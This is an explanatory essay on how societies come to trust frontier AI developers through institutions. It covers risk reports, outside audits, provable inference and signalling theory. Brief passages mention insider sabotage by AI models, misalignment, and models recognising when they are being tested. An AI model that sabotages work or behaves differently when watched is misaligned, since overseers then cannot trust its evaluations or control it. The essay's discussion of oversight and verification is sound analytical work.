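# How societies come to trust AI developers through institutions, and when that trust is warranted

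## Why can outsiders not simply check whether an AI developer deserves trust?

Trust in AI developers is the willingness of people and governments to leave important matters to the companies that build advanced AI models, although they cannot fully check or control what those companies do. It differs from trust in a chatbot's answers, since someone may find ChatGPT reliable for recipes and still wonder whether OpenAI, which makes it, would hold back a model that could help a terrorist. This trust matters most for *frontier AI developers*, the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Very few people outside these companies can inspect their models or internal records. Most outsiders rely instead on regulators, auditors, official tests and reputations, much as they do with banks and medicines.

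In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report*, an assessment of the chance that its own technology would contribute to a catastrophe. The company rated the risk "very low" for rapid automation of research, and "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models working inside an organisation and for chemical and biological weapons of known types. It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

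Six months later Anthropic raised one of the ratings. As Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company moved its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.)

Suppose a minister whose department wants to use Claude reads the new rating. The company looks candid for publicly raising its own risk estimate, but it may also have underestimated the risk in February, or its models may have become more dangerous since. The minister cannot tell from the word "low" which of these is true, and cannot inspect the company's files to find out.

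### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Several words that people use loosely in this debate have distinct meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to leave something that matters to another party whose conduct one cannot fully check or control | The minister is content to let Anthropic judge whether its models are safe |
| Reliance | Depending on someone in practice, whatever one thinks of them | The department uses Claude daily, though half the staff dislike the company |
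| Trustworthiness | The competence, honesty and motive to do what others are relying on one to do | Anthropic measured the risk well and reported it candidly |
| Warranted trust | Trust held for reasons that would probably be absent if the trusted party were not trustworthy | The minister goes by a check that a careless company would probably have failed |
| Default trust | Reliance that continues because nobody has checked or because there is no convenient alternative | The department keeps Claude because switching is a nuisance |

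The psychology review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between what makes an AI system worthy of trust, people's impression of it, and how they behave. It cites an experiment in which participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their minds about equally often after advice from either. The review covers AI systems rather than the companies that make them, but it gives a reason to be careful about concluding that the public trusts a company because people buy its product.

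*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers who all worked at Google or its laboratory Google DeepMind, argues that users of an AI assistant can place trust in both the assistant and its developer. Many philosophers hold that nobody can truly trust a machine, because trust involves expectations about the other party's motives and a machine has none, but developers do have motives. The paper holds that a developer deserves trust only if it has the competence to build an assistant that does what it should, and the motives and commitments to build one that serves its users' values and interests, which the paper calls alignment. In its example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her, but the company has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant may be competent,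 but it does not serve her interests, and she cannot see this because only the developer knows what the system optimises for.

Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when it is well founded given the evidence a person has. Warranted trust requires more. A minister who reads a thorough report and knows of no reason to doubt it may reasonably believe it, but the minister's trust is unwarranted if a careless company would have produced an equally thorough report.

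### Three meanings of "institutional trust"

Writers use "institutional trust" for three attitudes that a bank customer can hold at once. She may trust an institution, such as the central bank, to do its job. She may trust her local bank, although she knows nothing about its managers, because a supervisor inspects it and a public fund insures her deposit. This is *institution-based trust*. She may also trust the financial system as a whole, meaning that she expects the rules to hold and most cheats to get caught.

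These attitudes can conflict. A customer who trusts the banking supervisor will therefore distrust a bank it has just fined. In AI, a voter may trust the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, without trusting OpenAI. She may instead trust OpenAI because the Institute tests its models, or assume that somebody would have stopped anything dangerous. That last assumption is the easiest to make, but it is also the hardest to defend in a young industry like AI, which, as Manzini and colleagues note, lacks the settled standards and norms of older sectors.

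Some philosophers distinguish trust from *confidence*. A patient who enters a hospital knows nothing of the doctors' motives, but she is confident of good care because professional rules, certificates and laws govern the place. On this view, people should rely less on trust and more on guarantees when the other side may have competing interests. An AI developer that earns money from the product it vouches for clearly has competing interests.

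### What developers publish, and three gaps

Frontier developers publish a good deal. Anthropic issues a *system card* with each new model, reporting tests of the model's useful and dangerous abilities. Its risk reports cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and also describe the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have some stake in the conclusion, but the obstacles they describe are easy to see in Anthropic's case.

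Outsiders lack access to confidential facts. The contents list of the February risk report shows one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some secrecy is legitimate, as Brundage and colleagues accept, because rivals could copy a training method and attackers could use a description of security controls.

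But secrecy also hides failures. The February report lists automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons among the protections on Anthropic's more capable models. In August the company disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The disclosure counts in favour of the company's honesty but against its care. Outsiders learned of the lapse because Anthropic told them, and they could not have discovered it from the public documents alone.

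Outsiders may have the documents but lack the expertise to judge them. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, the section on misalignment runs to more than sixty pages and rests on eight main claims, several with sub-claims. One of its listed limitations is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. In a post titled *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader on the internet forum LessWrong tried to restate the argument in ordinary words. The reader noted, among other caveats, that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving its Mythos 5 model. Few ministers have staff who would notice this caveat or know how much it matters.

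Specialists do not always accept a developer's reading of the evidence. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Full access would not have made the answer obvious in the November assessment, where METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's uncertain.

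The developer largely decides which tests take place and which results are published. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), although it made no redactions. Outside evaluators' access to information and freedom to report it vary from one engagement to the next.

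A company that chooses which test results to publish can mislead outsiders even when every published figure is accurate. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of passing any one version of a safety test, and the company tries five versions with independent results, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. A reader who sees only the pass would be badly misled about how reliably the model passes. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that even when the testing tools are public, no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one people are using, or that the transcript is complete.

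### Believing what one cannot check

Everyone relies on beliefs they have not verified themselves, so these gaps do not by themselves prevent outsiders from knowing whether a developer deserves trust. The American philosopher John Hardwig began his article *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by observing that he held many beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If A has good reason to believe that B has good reason to believe something, then A has good reason to believe it too, even if A could not follow B's evidence.

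Hardwig's best example came from physics, where one might expect people to insist on checking. It was a paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of charmed particles, which are short-lived products of high-energy collisions. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and some would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular figure. If the paper contains knowledge, either people can know things on trust or only the group as a whole knows them. Hardwig thought a layman who refuses to defer in such cases is less rational than one who defers.

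*The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) argues that people who rely on an expert need to believe that the expert is competent and truthful, has done the work conscientiously, and has a fair idea of the limits of his or her own knowledge. Peer review and repeated experiments catch some failures, but people run those checks too, so their character also matters.

A minister can rely on a risk report without understanding the tests, but only with good reason to think that Anthropic knows how risky its models are and would say so. The physicists who measured the lifetime of a charmed particle had reasons of that kind, because colleagues had the skill to spot mistakes, other laboratories could repeat the work, and nobody's revenue depended on the result. An AI developer has a financial interest in its own assessment because it sells the models it is assessing.

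A layman who cannot judge the evidence may be no better at judging the expert, so Hardwig may only have moved the difficulty. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, thought a novice could still go by how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they hold, whether they have an interest in the answer, and how often they have been right. A developer that vouches for itself has an obvious interest in the answer. Agreement and credentials are worth little unless somebody outside the company has examined the evidence, so the question of trust in AI developers quickly becomes one about institutions.

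### Why outsiders ask for numbers

People who have little personal confidence in an expert often ask for figures. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that many officials and professionals adopted strict numerical methods under pressure from suspicious outsiders, whereas a common explanation is that they copied the success of the natural sciences. Groups with secure standing resisted these methods. Victorian actuaries, who assessed the finances of life insurers, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed rule could replace an experienced man's judgement. French state engineers, members of a prestigious corps, calculated the benefits of roads and railways but kept the freedom to interpret the results.

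The US Army Corps of Engineers had a harder time because it had to defend its dams and flood works before a quarrelsome Congress against rival agencies, power companies and railways. Under this pressure, cost-benefit analysis became a set of detailed rules over several decades. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

AI developers look more like the Corps than like the actuaries. They are new, rich and widely suspected, and they fill their system cards with test scores. Yet the headline ratings in Anthropic's risk reports are words such as "low", which are judgements by the company's own staff. A sceptical reader will want a number behind the word, but the same people would produce that number. The Corps' opponents could dispute its estimates with estimates of their own, whereas outsiders cannot recalculate the result of an unpublished test on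 an unreleased model. Porter also warned that rules designed to satisfy distrustful outsiders can crowd out expert judgement that the decision needed. That could be a serious loss in AI, where the tests themselves go out of date quickly.

### Could technical proof remove the need for trust?

A mathematical proof does not depend on the good character of whoever supplies it, so cryptography seems to offer a way out. The most developed work concerns a narrow question: which model produced this answer? In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and several partner institutions point out that a user has no reliable way to tell. A routing service might pass the request to a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the reply on its way. Their prototype, FlashProve, works roughly as follows:

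1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It cannot later swap in a different model under the same fingerprint.
2. For each request, the provider runs the model and also computes a proof that these weights produced this reply.
3. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint.

The method has to be *complete*, so that an honest provider can always convince the user, and *sound*, so that a dishonest one has almost no chance of doing so. It should also be *zero-knowledge*, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the secret weights.

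Proving which AI model produced a reply still takes far more computing than producing the reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for a test on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is about 19 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 20 seconds. The provider's overhead was about 72 times the normal computing per chip, and 94 times under the heaviest load. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress". Providers might avoid most of this overhead by proving only a random sample of replies, provided that someone else picks the sample after the replies have gone out. At an overhead of 72 times, proving one reply in a thousand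 would add about 7 per cent to the provider's computing.

If an outside evaluator received proofs during its tests, and the public later received proofs that matched the same fingerprint, everyone could be sure that the evaluator had tested the model now in use. That would answer half of Tang's complaint but leave open whether the transcript is complete. A proof would also be equally valid for a dangerous model and a safe one. It would have been valid for all of those 133 million contractor exchanges, because it covers the model's calculation and not the separate filters around it.

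A proof about answers also does not show how the developer trained the model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, treats checking training as a separate and probably harder task. She adds that even proving which models are running requires further measures to account for undeclared computing.

Users of such proofs also take on new dependencies. Anthropic's team wrote formal proofs of FlashProve's security in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code, so a person still has to read the Lean statements and compare. Another approach, which takes less computation, uses security features in modern chips to confirm which model a machine has loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that this requires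 trust in the companies that designed and made the chip.

The mathematics that proves a model's identity can in principle also show that a committed model reached a stated score on a stated test, and developers may in time offer such proofs. But a citizen who believes a developer is safe to rely on needs five conditions to hold. The tested model must be the one in use, the tests must have been competent, the company must have reported the results in full, somebody must have read them correctly, and the company must go on behaving as it did. If each condition has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all five hold 59 per cent of the time. A perfect proof of model identity raises that figure to 66 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, because the real conditions are neither equally likely nor independent. The other four conditions all concern what people chose to test, report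 and do next, and for those an outsider still has to trust someone.

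## How do institutions lead strangers to trust one another?

Americans in the nineteenth century also had to rely on people they could not check. *Production of Trust* (1986), by the sociologist Lynne Zucker, uses the experience of the United States from 1840 to 1920 to explain where trust comes from. She defines trust as a set of expectations that everyone in an exchange shares, for instance that the buyer will pay on delivery and that a barrel marked "flour" contains flour.

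On one view, institutions lead strangers to trust one another mainly by establishing what they can expect of each other, and only secondarily by punishing cheats. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, traces this idea to the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Garfinkel and his students deliberately broke the unspoken rules of everyday encounters, and people reacted with surprise and confusion because they had been relying on rules they had never thought about.

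Zucker distinguished three ways in which people produce such expectations:

- *Process-based trust* comes from past dealings, at first hand or by reputation. One of her examples is the exchange of gifts, in which each gift creates an expectation of something in return.
- *Characteristic-based trust* comes from social similarity. Two traders with the same family background or ethnicity expect to understand a bargain in the same way.
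- *Institution-based trust*, the kind that a bank customer has when a supervisor inspects her bank, comes from formal structures. Zucker's examples include membership of a profession or association.

### Trade among strangers, 1840 to 1920

Process-based trust takes little effort to build in a settled town, where people deal with the same shopkeeper for years and hear how he treats others. It weakened when immigrants arrived whose past dealings nobody in the new country knew, and when people already there moved around and left their reputations behind. Long-distance trade also weakened it by bringing together buyers and sellers who would never meet. So did the instability of firms, because a customer who had learned to rely on one might soon have to start again with another.

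People still wanted to trade with others they didn't know personally, so a market developed for institutional substitutes for personal knowledge. These substitutes can be sold because they work with many trading partners. Membership of a respected association helps a seller with every buyer who has heard of it, while the trust between a shopkeeper and a regular customer helps them only with each other.

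Some institutions already helped strangers trust one another before the period Zucker describes. *Lawyers as Trusted Agents in Nineteenth-Century American Commerce* (2019) argues that fiduciary law, which obliges an agent to put the client's interests first, significantly influenced economic growth early in the century. Zucker's account is therefore better read as describing a rapid expansion of such institutions than their beginning.

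AI developers are somewhat like a new firm in a distant city. Anthropic is five years old, and most of its users have dealt with it only briefly and over everyday tasks. Some people rely on shared characteristics instead, preferring a developer from their own country or one whose leaders share their politics. The institutions that could substitute for experience are still few and new. The period Zucker studied lasted eighty years, so institutions for AI may not appear as soon as people need them.

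Zucker's theory also does not explain why people trust an institution once it exists. In *Trusting Organizations*, Kroeger (2012) objects that work in this tradition treats trust as the almost automatic result of favourable conditions and neglects what individuals do. Möllering adds that people who trust each other because of an institution must also trust the institution, so Zucker's explanation of trust between strangers depends on also explaining why people trust professions, banks and laws.

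### Confidence, trust and the assumption that others are watching

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in *Trust and Power* (1979) that trust reduces complexity for the person who has it. The future could unfold in more ways than anyone can think through, and a person who took every possibility seriously could not act at all.

Lewis and Weigert (1985) explain in *Trust as a Social Reality* that people cannot rely on prediction alone. They can use evidence to rule out some futures as unlikely, but they lack the time to do this for everything that matters. Trust is quicker, because a person who trusts acts as if certain possible futures will not happen. A minister whose department adopts Claude cannot plan for every way Anthropic might fail, so she treats most of those failures as impossible. This simplifies her decision but does not make the failures any less likely.

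In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988, reissued in 2000), Luhmann later distinguished trust from confidence by whether a person chooses between alternatives, unlike the philosophers' distinction between the same two words. A pedestrian who goes out each morning without considering taking a weapon has *confidence* in other people. A parent who hires a babysitter could stay at home instead, and so *trusts* the babysitter. When disappointed, the parent regrets the decision, while the pedestrian blames others or the world. Luhmann added that trust arises only where the possible damage may exceed the advantage, because otherwise the decision is a simple calculation.

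By this test the minister trusts Anthropic, since she could buy another company's model or none. A citizen who never uses AI has made no such choice, but if a developer releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, she still bears the risk. At best she can have confidence in the developers, and if she loses it, according to Luhmann, she can only "feel unhappy and complain about it".

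Losing trust and losing confidence have different effects. People who lose trust withdraw. Luhmann's example is wealthy Brazilians who invested in unneeded apartment buildings instead of industry. People who lose confidence have nothing to withdraw and become alienated, often with no immediate effect on the system. A developer could therefore lose the confidence of most of the public and see little change in its sales. Luhmann thought that elections can partly turn confidence into trust by giving people a choice, and laws on AI might do the same for citizens who have no other say over developers.

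In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen tested some of these ideas in interviews about trust between people. He found that trust and risk are better understood as different ways of seeing a situation than as parts of one decision. That counts against Luhmann's picture of someone who sees the risk and then decides to trust, but not against his point about having alternatives.

Luhmann also argued that people can trust a system too complicated to understand because they need to trust only the controls inside it, which experts maintain. They assume, too, that everyone else trusts the system. Lewis and Weigert call this "trust in trust" and stress how much it rests on appearances, since people go on trusting a system as long as everything seems to be in order.

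Trust that rests on other people's trust works well for money. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects others to accept it, and their acceptance gives the note its value. The same reasoning is much weaker for AI. Assuming that somebody competent has checked a model does not make the model safe, and if everyone assumes this, fewer people may check. The American sociologist Susan Shapiro worried, as Luhmann did not, about who controls the controllers, because the guardians who police trusted parties must themselves be trusted.

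### Meeting the system through a person

People rarely see a system's controls, but they do meet the people who work in it. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens based his account of modern trust on these meetings. He studied trust in *expert systems*, the bodies of technical and professional knowledge, such as medicine, that people depend on without understanding them. He called this trust a "faceless commitment", and the places where people meet a system's representatives *access points*. A patient judges medicine largely by encounters with doctors, nurses and midwives.

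Giddens called what happens at access points *facework*, a term he took from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had used it for the way people maintain the image they present to others. In Giddens's version, representatives maintain the image of a whole system. According to Möllering's summary, they plan their conduct carefully to quell doubts, and the public accepts the system for practical purposes while remaining somewhat sceptical.

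Kroeger (2017), in *FACEWORK*, found that later writers had used the term "facework" loosely, and defined it formally. In his account, facework turns trust in a person into trust in an institutional system. It succeeds when people see the system's representative using its rules and resources to behave in a trustworthy way. For example, a doctor who explains that a colleague must confirm her diagnosis before she operates wins some trust for the hospital as well as for herself, while a doctor who is merely charming wins trust only for herself.

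Kroeger's earlier article explains how the transfer can fail. Trust in a representative extends to the organisation only if the outsider sees the representative's conduct as typical of the organisation and as a product of its roles and routines. Conduct also includes improvisation, and outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. An organisation may therefore get credit for one employee's personal virtues. It may also lose trust because of a poor representative, even if everyone recognises that person as untypical, because people wonder why it gave them the job.

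Outsiders meet an AI developer mainly through its chief executive's interviews, its published reports and the product itself. The product is an unusual access point. A polite and careful chatbot may lead people to think well of the company, but the company designed that politeness, and the chatbot is not accountable to colleagues or a licensing body. Executives are closer to Giddens's experts, but the rules they can draw on are mostly their company's own. A doctor who mentions a second opinion is referring to a duty that her profession can enforce against her. By contrast, when Anthropic raised its own risk rating in August, it was following a procedure that it had largely written and could rewrite. The candour may have been real, but outsiders could learn from it about the company's present managers and little about what would bind their successors.

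### AI as an institution

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply Giddens to public trust in AI. They argue against a common approach based on trust between colleagues, in which a person judges someone's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards argue that the public cannot complete any of these steps for AI. Ordinary people lack the expertise to assess a model, and often do not know that they are dealing with one. They cannot weigh risks they do not understand. They also have little opportunity to refuse AI, since it is part of services they use anyway, so their distrust does not reduce companies' sales.

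"The Sanction of Authority: Promoting Public Trust in AI" concludes that the public can relate to AI only as an abstraction, which it calls "AI-as-an-institution". The term refers to the wider arrangement that sets rules for AI companies and supplies the means to enforce them, not to the companies themselves. The paper argues that people distrust AI because they notice that no such arrangement protects them, and that their distrust has little to do with failing to understand how AI works.

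Giddens held that social structures have three dimensions, and Knowles and Richards use them to show what is missing in AI.

| Dimension | Meaning | What AI lacked in 2021 | Conduct that builds trust | Conduct that damages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signification | Shared signs, as a white coat marks a doctor | An agreed way to recognise trustworthy AI | Explaining what "trustworthy" means in terms of public worries | Giving purely technical reasons |
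| Legitimation | Norms, made visible when someone is punished for breaking them | Ethical principles with agreed ways to apply them | Announcing that a harmful system has been found and withdrawn | Hiding failures, or letting each company certify itself |
| Domination | Power to control things and people | Competent auditors who can enforce the law | Pointing to records that outside auditors examine | Grand promises about future AI |

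The three dimensions depend on each other. Auditors cannot enforce a rule against unfair systems until someone has settled what counts as evidence of unfairness, and a definition of fairness is of little use if nobody can punish a breach. Knowles and Richards want to connect the three through standard documentation for AI systems, written for auditors rather than consumers. Richards, who works at IBM, is partly recommending his own work, since he had already helped develop such documents, called FactSheets. The two also want something like case law, a growing collection of decisions about particular systems, so that regulators judge consistently.

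Knowles and Richards argue that explaining AI to the public may reduce trust. A company that publishes a simple account of how its model works implies that people need to understand it, either to choose the right AI or to challenge its decisions. An airline would likewise alarm passengers if it advised them to study how the engines work. People need to know instead that someone with the right skills can examine the system and has the power to act. Their argument applies to simplified explanations for the general public, and Knowles and Richards do not object to outside scrutiny or lawsuits.

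Knowles and Richards argue from theory and do not test their claim about the cause of distrust, so better understanding might matter more than they allow. Their premise that nobody consciously adopts AI is also dated, since many people now deliberately choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Kroeger's work fits this situation better. He points out that people can identify an organisation, test it through repeated dealings and leave it for a competitor, which they cannot do with a whole social system. But users can test a developer only on what they see. The risks that concern governments most fall on users and non-users alike, and Knowles and Richards are still right that individual choice protects nobody from those risks.

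They are less convincing when they argue that seeking to earn trust forces a company to become more trustworthy. The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt the formal structures expected of them without changing how they work. A safety committee that meets and writes minutes but changes nothing is one example. Public pressure for visible rules could produce many such structures in AI, so the enforcement in the bottom row of the table matters more than the signs in the top row.

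### Do institutions produce trust or replace it?

Zucker, Giddens, and Knowles and Richards all assume that institutions can create trust, but the American sociologist Mark Granovetter denied it. His *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985) argued that economic life is *embedded* in personal relations, meaning that people buy, hire and lend largely within networks of acquaintances who have obligations to each other. He thought these relations were mainly responsible for trust in business, because general morality is too vague to explain why people trust one partner and not another, and contracts and hierarchies only substitute for trust by making cheating less worthwhile. He also pointed out that personal ties give swindlers opportunities.

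In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), Shapiro complained that Granovetter's article never defined trust, and much of the dispute does depend on the definition. Granovetter later defined it, in *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes* (2005), as confidence that others will do the right thing even though their incentives clearly point the other way. If a regulator changes the incentives, trust in this sense becomes unnecessary. But if trust means shared expectations, as it does for Zucker, it can come from a regulator as easily as from a friend.

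Suppose a law fines any developer that releases a model without testing whether it helps with biological weapons. A citizen who then expects the tests to happen has the kind of trust Zucker described. Granovetter would say that she trusts the inspectors and the courts, and that the developer only fears the fine. The two views differ on what she should expect where the law doesn't apply, such as with a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was passed. She has reason to expect good conduct there if the law has also changed what the company's staff regard as normal, but not if it has only replaced trust.

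The little evidence available supports parts of both views. *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data in Space Science*, by Zucker and Darby, used a large set of interviews about collaborations in space science and geophysics. It found that scientists built more new institutions when they had a greater need for trust, and fewer when they started with a better endowment. This suggests that people turn to formal arrangements when existing ones run short, which both Zucker and Granovetter would expect. The study also found some evidence that building institutions led to more valuable science. *Creating value in global knowledge networks*, by Snow, followed one collaboration, Blade.org, over five years and concluded that neither personal nor impersonal trust was enough alone. Both studies concern partners who worked together, so their findings may not apply to the public, which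 does not work with AI developers.

According to Luhmann, institutions can support trust without guaranteeing anyone's conduct. Law that reliably protects property and civil rights makes people secure enough to take chances on others. A department that could recover its losses in court and quickly switch suppliers can trust a developer more readily than one that could do neither. But this works only for damage that can be repaired. No court could compensate people for a large catastrophe, so the public needs institutions that prevent the worst harms.

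Granovetter's argument also points to a danger in AI, where the industry is small and developers, evaluators and officials often know each other. Officials who trust a company because they have friends there may know more about it than they could learn from any document. But the public, without such friends, cannot tell whether the officials' trust comes from knowledge or from friendship.

### The leap of faith

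Institutions and friends both leave some uncertainty, and Möllering holds that trust always includes a leap of faith. In this leap, which he calls *suspension*, a person sets the remaining doubt aside and acts as if it were settled. The idea comes from the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who saw in trust an element of almost religious faith that reasons may support but do not explain. Möllering concludes that more controls never produce trust by themselves, because at some point a person has to accept the assurance on offer and stop asking for more.

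Rational-choice theorists such as the American sociologist James Coleman disagree and treat trust as a bet. Suppose that relying on a developer brings a gain *G* if the company is trustworthy and a loss *L* if it is not, and that *p* is the probability that it is trustworthy. Relying on it brings a net gain on average if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means *p* must exceed *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss is three times the gain, *p* must be above 75 per cent. The person compares *p* with this threshold and needs no faith. Möllering agrees with the economist Oliver Williamson that this is calculation and that Coleman should not have called it trust.

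The formula supports Möllering best when the stakes are extreme. If the possible loss is a thousand times the gain, *p* must exceed 99.9 per cent. A minister cannot tell from the evidence available to her whether the chance that a developer is trustworthy is 99.5 or 99.95 per cent, yet she should refuse at the first figure and go ahead at the second. If she goes ahead, she sets aside a doubt that she could not resolve. She could also refuse, which is consistent with the claim that all trust involves a leap.

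It is less clear that trust always involves this leap. Someone who has never wondered whether the banks are safe, or an office worker who uses whatever AI model the employer provides, has no doubt to set aside. Möllering includes such cases by counting everyday, taken-for-granted belief as a kind of suspension. This makes the claim hard to refute, but it also blurs the difference between overcoming a doubt and never having had one. The difference matters for AI because people who have considered the risks may notice when the evidence changes, while people who trust by default may keep trusting because they don't read the bad news.

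All trust requires a leap, but some trust is less blind than other trust. Lewis and Weigert describe reason and experience as the platform from which people leap, and these provide more support in some cases than in others. A minister who relies on an inspector with full access and the power to stop a release has less doubt left to set aside than one who relies on the company's own report. Möllering's theory explains how both ministers come to trust, but it can't be used to judge which of them is right, because the victim of a fraud sets doubts aside in the same way.

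His examples mostly concern people who risk something of their own, such as patients who consent to surgery. But a minister who accepts a developer's assurances takes a risk on behalf of millions of others, most of whom have not seen the assurances and had no part in the decision.

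## When does a sign of trustworthiness carry information?

A minister who accepts an AI developer's assurances can see its published policy, its safety team and perhaps a favourable review by an outside evaluator, but she cannot see how honest or competent the company is. In "Trust in Signs" (2001), the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta called the hidden qualities that make someone trustworthy *krypta*, and the visible signs of those qualities *manifesta*. To decide whether to trust the company, the minister has to decide whether to trust the signs, which they called the "secondary problem of trust". According to Cook, in *Trust in Society*, the collection in which the essay appeared, they considered this the central problem.

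Signs of trustworthiness can mislead because untrustworthy people know which signs others look for. Gambetta studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who have to decide in seconds whether a stranger is a customer or a robber. Experienced drivers stop only at well-lit corners, so experienced passengers wait there, and robbers soon learn to wait there too. Similarly, once governments ask AI developers for a safety policy, careless developers have as much reason to publish one as careful ones.

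### What makes a sign hard to copy

Bacharach and Gambetta took their answer from signalling theory, which Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. Beckert (2005) explains in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* that nobody will fake a sign if showing it is worthwhile for trustworthy people but not for opportunists. In Spence's example, an employer can learn something about a worker from a diploma only if good workers find it easier to earn than bad ones do.

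Suppose a reputation for safety would win a developer government contracts worth £50 million. A demanding outside test costs a careful company £10 million, because it has already done most of the work, and a careless company £60 million, because it would first have to rebuild its safeguards. Only the careful company takes the test, so a pass is strong evidence that a company is careful. If the contracts grow to £100 million, the careless company also has a reason to take the test. If it has to rebuild its safeguards to pass, the government loses nothing, because the test has made the company safer. But if it can spend the money on learning how to pass instead, a pass is no longer much evidence of safety. A sign of trustworthiness that was reliable while an industry was small may therefore become unreliable once there is more money to be won.

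A sign of trustworthiness carries information when a less honest company would be less likely to give it. It isn't enough that the sign harms any company that gives it. Anthropic embarrassed itself by admitting that its biological weapons filters had been off for contractors. The admission is good evidence of honesty if the lapse would otherwise have stayed secret, because a less honest company would then have kept quiet. It is much weaker evidence if someone was about to report the lapse. Raising a risk rating from "very low" to "low" is less embarrassing, and a dishonest company might do it simply to look candid.

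### How far a sign should change a judgement

Few signs separate trustworthy companies perfectly from untrustworthy ones, but an imperfect sign can still be useful. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how useful:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of trustworthy parties that show it ÷ share of untrustworthy parties that show it)

Suppose 30 out of 100 companies are trustworthy, and 90 per cent of the trustworthy companies and 60 per cent of the others hold a safety seal. Then 27 trustworthy companies and 42 others hold the seal, so the probability that a company with the seal is trustworthy is 27 out of 69, or 39 per cent. The seal is 1.5 times as common among trustworthy companies as among the others, so it multiplies the odds that a company is trustworthy by 1.5, from about 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 0.64.

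| Trustworthy companies with the seal | Other companies with the seal | Ratio | Chance that a company with the seal is trustworthy | Chance that a company without it is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 22% | 63% |

Nearly all the trustworthy companies hold the seal in both of the top two rows. The chance that a holder is trustworthy rises from 39 per cent in the top row to 79 per cent in the second entirely because fewer untrustworthy companies hold the seal, and holders rarely advertise how many do. When the possible loss is three times the possible gain, the threshold for trust is 75 per cent. The seal in the second row meets that threshold, while the one in the top row falls far below it.

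In the bottom row, the seal counts against its holder. This can happen when dishonest companies need a seal more than honest ones do. Beckert cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that an untrustworthy party may be able to invest more in signs of trustworthiness than an honest one. Shapiro observed that some swindlers apply for inspections and licences, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a pass attracts customers. Something similar happened with TRUSTe, an American privacy seal for websites.

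The last column shows that an outsider can learn more from a missing seal than from a seal. In the top row, having the seal raises the chance from 30 to only 39 per cent, but lacking it cuts the chance to 10 per cent. Governments could use a weak seal like this to rule companies out, but not to choose among those that have it.

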